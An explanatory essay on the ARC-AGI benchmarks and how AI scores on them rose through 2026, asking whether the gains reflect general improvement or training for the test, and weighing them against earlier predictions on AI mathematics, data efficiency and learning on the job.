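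ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, has up to seven controls and must work out the aim without instructions. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at most half as long as two separate programs, which would suggest the games were too similar.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how the scoring worked at launch. If a good human beginner finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model's score for that level is

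(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1

A model scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the person, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. A model can therefore finish and still score near zero. Only actions count, so the time a model spends thinking between them does not affect its score.

### The scores

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the original puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024, even though developers were making language models vastly larger. Scores rose when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. AI mastered the later versions of the puzzles much faster.

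| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | | 0.37% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 79% | |

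Chollet and colleagues reported the o3 score in their 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize verified the Opus 4.5 score. The July scores come from Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives the Claude Fable 5.2 score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

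The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the developer's own software keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. The adapted one seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because human players can remember their earlier reasoning between moves.

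A few months earlier, the models' mistakes had looked fundamental. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules.

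GPT-6 Astra instead worked out each game's rules and recorded them in its own compact notation. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

The comparison favours the model in some ways. ARC Prize paid its human players for their time and for each game they finished, so they had little reason to save moves. It also estimated that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while a full test of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000. But Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, and by that measure GPT-6 Astra did better than most people. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra AGI, because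 the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

### What became of the flat line

In the spring of 2025, some people who doubted that AGI would arrive by 2030 cited ARC-AGI-2 as evidence. Ordinary people could solve its puzzles, but every GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 scored about zero. The doubters thought this flat trend was more informative about general intelligence than METR's rising one.

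Others replied that the puzzles' designers had looked for tasks that AI found hard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) confirms that every version of the test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Low scores just after a launch therefore result from the test's design. They still show a weakness in AI, but not how long it will last.

The S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index shows why a flat line can be misleading. The table uses Epoch AI's slope for the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

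| Model's capability compared with the benchmark's difficulty | 30 points below | 20 below | 10 below | Equal | 10 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 1.5% | 11% | 50% | 89% |

A model that improves steadily will score almost nothing on a hard benchmark for a long time and then rise quickly, so the long run of near-zero scores was not evidence that AI lacked the ability. It was not evidence that AI would soon succeed either, because a score of zero doesn't show whether a model's ability is 30 or 300 points below the benchmark's difficulty.

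The doubters had said that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 within a few years would show some progress towards AGI, and that several more years of low scores would show very little. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% only 16 months after the benchmark appeared, so by the doubters' own standard there has been some progress. They also had other reasons for expecting AGI late, such as AI's small effect on the economy, and a high score is not evidence against those.

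### A general improvement or training for the test

AI may have mastered these tests because it was improving at everything, or because developers trained it for them. The speed of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 does not show which explanation is right. With the slope used above, going from 3% to 95.8% takes a gain of about 31 points on Epoch AI's index. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, or 21 in the 18 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so by this estimate progress on ARC-AGI-2 was unusually fast. But Lewis found that newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If that is true of ARC-AGI-2, the rise takes about 21 points, which matches the general trend.

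ARC-AGI-3 scores probably rose faster than the general trend. With the steeper slope, the rise from 0.37% to 79% in the standard setup corresponds to a gain of about 22 points, compared with the nine expected from the trend over those eight months. Taking square roots of the scores, which roughly undoes the scoring rule, reduces the gain to about 15 points, still above the trend.

There is more direct evidence that developers' training covered the puzzles. ARC-AGI represents colours as numbers, and when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. Gemini 3's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a strong sign that the model was trained on plenty of ARC-AGI data, whether or not Google intended it. The paper also describes how a developer could train for the test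 without seeing the secret puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats this millions of times.

Small specialised programs can also get high scores. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC-AGI data. Training it and producing the answers took about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of a public set of the original puzzles but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a competition entry that could run offline reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in December 2026.

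Training for the test explains the game results less fully. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made strategy for one game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, so it cannot have relied on strategies for particular games. The model was also improving elsewhere, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

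OpenAI may still have trained the model on thousands of similar games. If so, the model learned how to learn games of that kind, which is a real ability but a narrower one than Chollet had in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support to this view. It solved more than 90% of both sets of puzzles, but its skill at finding rules in still pictures did not carry over well to games. The standard setup explains part of this gap, since OpenAI reported a much better result with its own software.

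Forecasting the trend did not require knowing the cause. In July, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still low, Romero noted that extending the trend line implied saturation by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached saturation in September, in the adapted setup. But it would have been wrong to infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's success at the puzzles that the model could already learn any simple task.

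A better test of general learning ability would be models' scores on each new version of ARC-AGI before any developer can prepare for it. So far models have always started near zero, but that is partly because the designers choose tasks that current AI fails. To avoid this bias, someone would have to design a new kind of task without first checking that AI finds it hard. ARC Prize now wants to test open-ended invention. Critics who rely on each new version risk repeating the "god of the gaps" mistake, although ARC Prize said from the start that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

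### Benson-Tilsen's three predictions

In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a reader asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen to name things that AGI could do but that he did not expect AI to do soon. He gave three:

- come up by itself with many mathematical concepts that are about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science by itself
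- perform as well as the language models of the time after training on 300 times less data

Two proofs from 2026 bear on the predictions about concepts and science. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 2002, implies that for many problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is about as hard as solving the hardest problems of this type exactly. In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

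**Insightful science.** This prediction no longer holds, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof uses a completely new construction. Proofs of this kind typically turn one problem into another, and finding a construction that does so is often the hardest part, so it would be strange to call this proof uninsightful. A defender of the prediction could reply that the AI did not do everything by itself, because people had already stated the conjecture and knew why it was important. Kirgis and colleagues also tested research agents that had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer a question, and the agents did badly. The prediction is therefore still somewhat plausible for research that requires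 more than solving a known problem.

**Mathematical concepts.** Events have not clearly disproved this prediction, because one new construction is not "many concepts". Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature* in May that mathematicians were starting to see glimpses of original thought in AI's work, including surprising connections between different parts of mathematics. In August, Gary Marcus wrote in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that he saw no evidence that AI could build theories. He drew on a July lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who distinguishes building theories from solving open problems. The autumn's proofs came after Marcus's article, but they are also solutions to open problems.

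Benson-Tilsen had expected AI to do very impressive things on what he calls "algebraic" problems, where the necessary concepts already exist and the work is to combine them. He found it harder to imagine AI developing concepts to understand its material, then developing further concepts to understand those, and so on. The distinction is reasonable, but he admitted he could not reliably say how algebraic a given problem was. If people judge this only after AI has solved a problem, they can call any solved problem algebraic, and no proof can count against his view.

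A reader suggested a stricter test, in which an AI that had never seen any human mathematics would have to solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, starting from only the basic axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be astonishing. The 2026 proofs do not meet this standard, because the models that produced them had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. A slower test is whether mathematicians start using concepts from AI's proofs in their own work, since Lean can check that a proof is correct but not whether its ideas are worth developing.

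Neither prediction includes a required success rate, and the companies have not made it easy to find out how often AI succeeds. Marcus complained that OpenAI's announcement of Astra's first results did not list the problems the model had failed to solve. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then reproduced about half of the results within a day using a model that was already public. Marcus suspected that choosing suitable problems had mattered as much as the new model. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he added that mathematics is a special case partly because computers can generate unlimited practice problems with answers known to be correct.

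The prediction about training data still stands. The proofs show what models can do after training, not how much data the training took.

### Learning from less data

Even a model that used 300 times less data would need far more than a person. Meta trained Llama 3, a leading open model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Dividing that by 300 leaves 50 billion tokens, or nearly 40 billion words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge estimate that a child encounters up to about 100 million words by age 13, so the model would still have read several hundred times as much.

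Benson-Tilsen had first considered 1,000 or even 10,000, and chose 300 to make the prediction less safe. He said that a 20-fold reduction would not surprise him much, because a lot of training data is of poor quality. He also ruled out training a small model to copy the internal activity of a large one and then claiming that the small model had needed little data, because the large model would already have extracted the knowledge from its own huge dataset.

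In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski argued that the gap might close without a fundamentally new idea. Besides citing the BabyLM results, he pointed out that larger models generally learn more from each piece of data. If data efficiency improved as quickly as computing efficiency has, about threefold a year, a 300-fold gain would take just over five years. But the two can improve separately, since a developer can save computing power by training a smaller model on more data, which makes data efficiency worse.

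The sharpest version of the opposing argument is *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay originally titled *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*. It compares people with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of playing time, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much experience.

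The essay gives several reasons why developers cannot make up the difference with more data and computing power. Many skills leave few records to learn from. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons. The essay also cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world produces in a year. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

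Part of this argument is already out of date. The essay treats language models' failure to produce a single correct new idea in any academic field as a sign that they cannot generalise, but the proofs of 2026 are counterexamples. The point about electricity is a strong objection to relying on scale alone, but much of AI's recent progress came from better algorithms.

The comparison with AlphaStar also combines efficiency at acquiring background knowledge with efficiency at learning a new game. AlphaStar began with no knowledge of the world, while a person who takes up StarCraft II already understands objects, goals and opponents. It is fairer to compare the person with a trained language model that is given a new game, and in ARC-AGI-3 such a model needs fewer actions than most people. Training the model still takes vastly more data than raising a child. That matters less for tasks that resemble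 something in the training data, and more for fields such as psychotherapy, where hardly any data exists.

### Learning on the job

AlphaStar could not learn from the people it played. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it, so its skills stay fixed. Some top StarCraft II players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few hundred opponents played it repeatedly and found its weaknesses. The essay suggests that AlphaStar had the advantage in a five-game match, but that a person would win a 100-game match spread over a month.

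Today's models can partly make up for this by keeping notes. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software preserved more of its earlier reasoning. Within a single game, a good record of past moves seems to substitute adequately for learning. A job that lasts for months is harder, because the record grows too long to reread and the model has to know which parts matter. For much the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories.

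Models can also keep learning after their main training. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, the best entries slightly adjusted the model's weights for each puzzle, using the few examples in it. This method, known as test-time training, raised the top score on the private puzzles to 53.5%. The result shows that a model can learn usefully from a handful of examples, at least when it can check the rule it infers against them. Employees seldom get such clear examples, and a model that keeps changing may lose old skills as it gains new ones.

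People who expect AGI soon can reply that developers release new models every few months and can train each one on what happened to the last. That is probably often enough to keep up with changes that affect everyone, such as a new programming language. It would not help much with knowledge that only one employer has, unless the employer let the developer train on its records.

That kind of knowledge can help a great deal, as METR's engineers showed by how quickly they worked on their own software. Most benchmarks don't measure this advantage, because both people and models start each task knowing nothing about the organisation. A direct test would give a person and a model the same job for six months and count how often each repeated a mistake that someone had already corrected.
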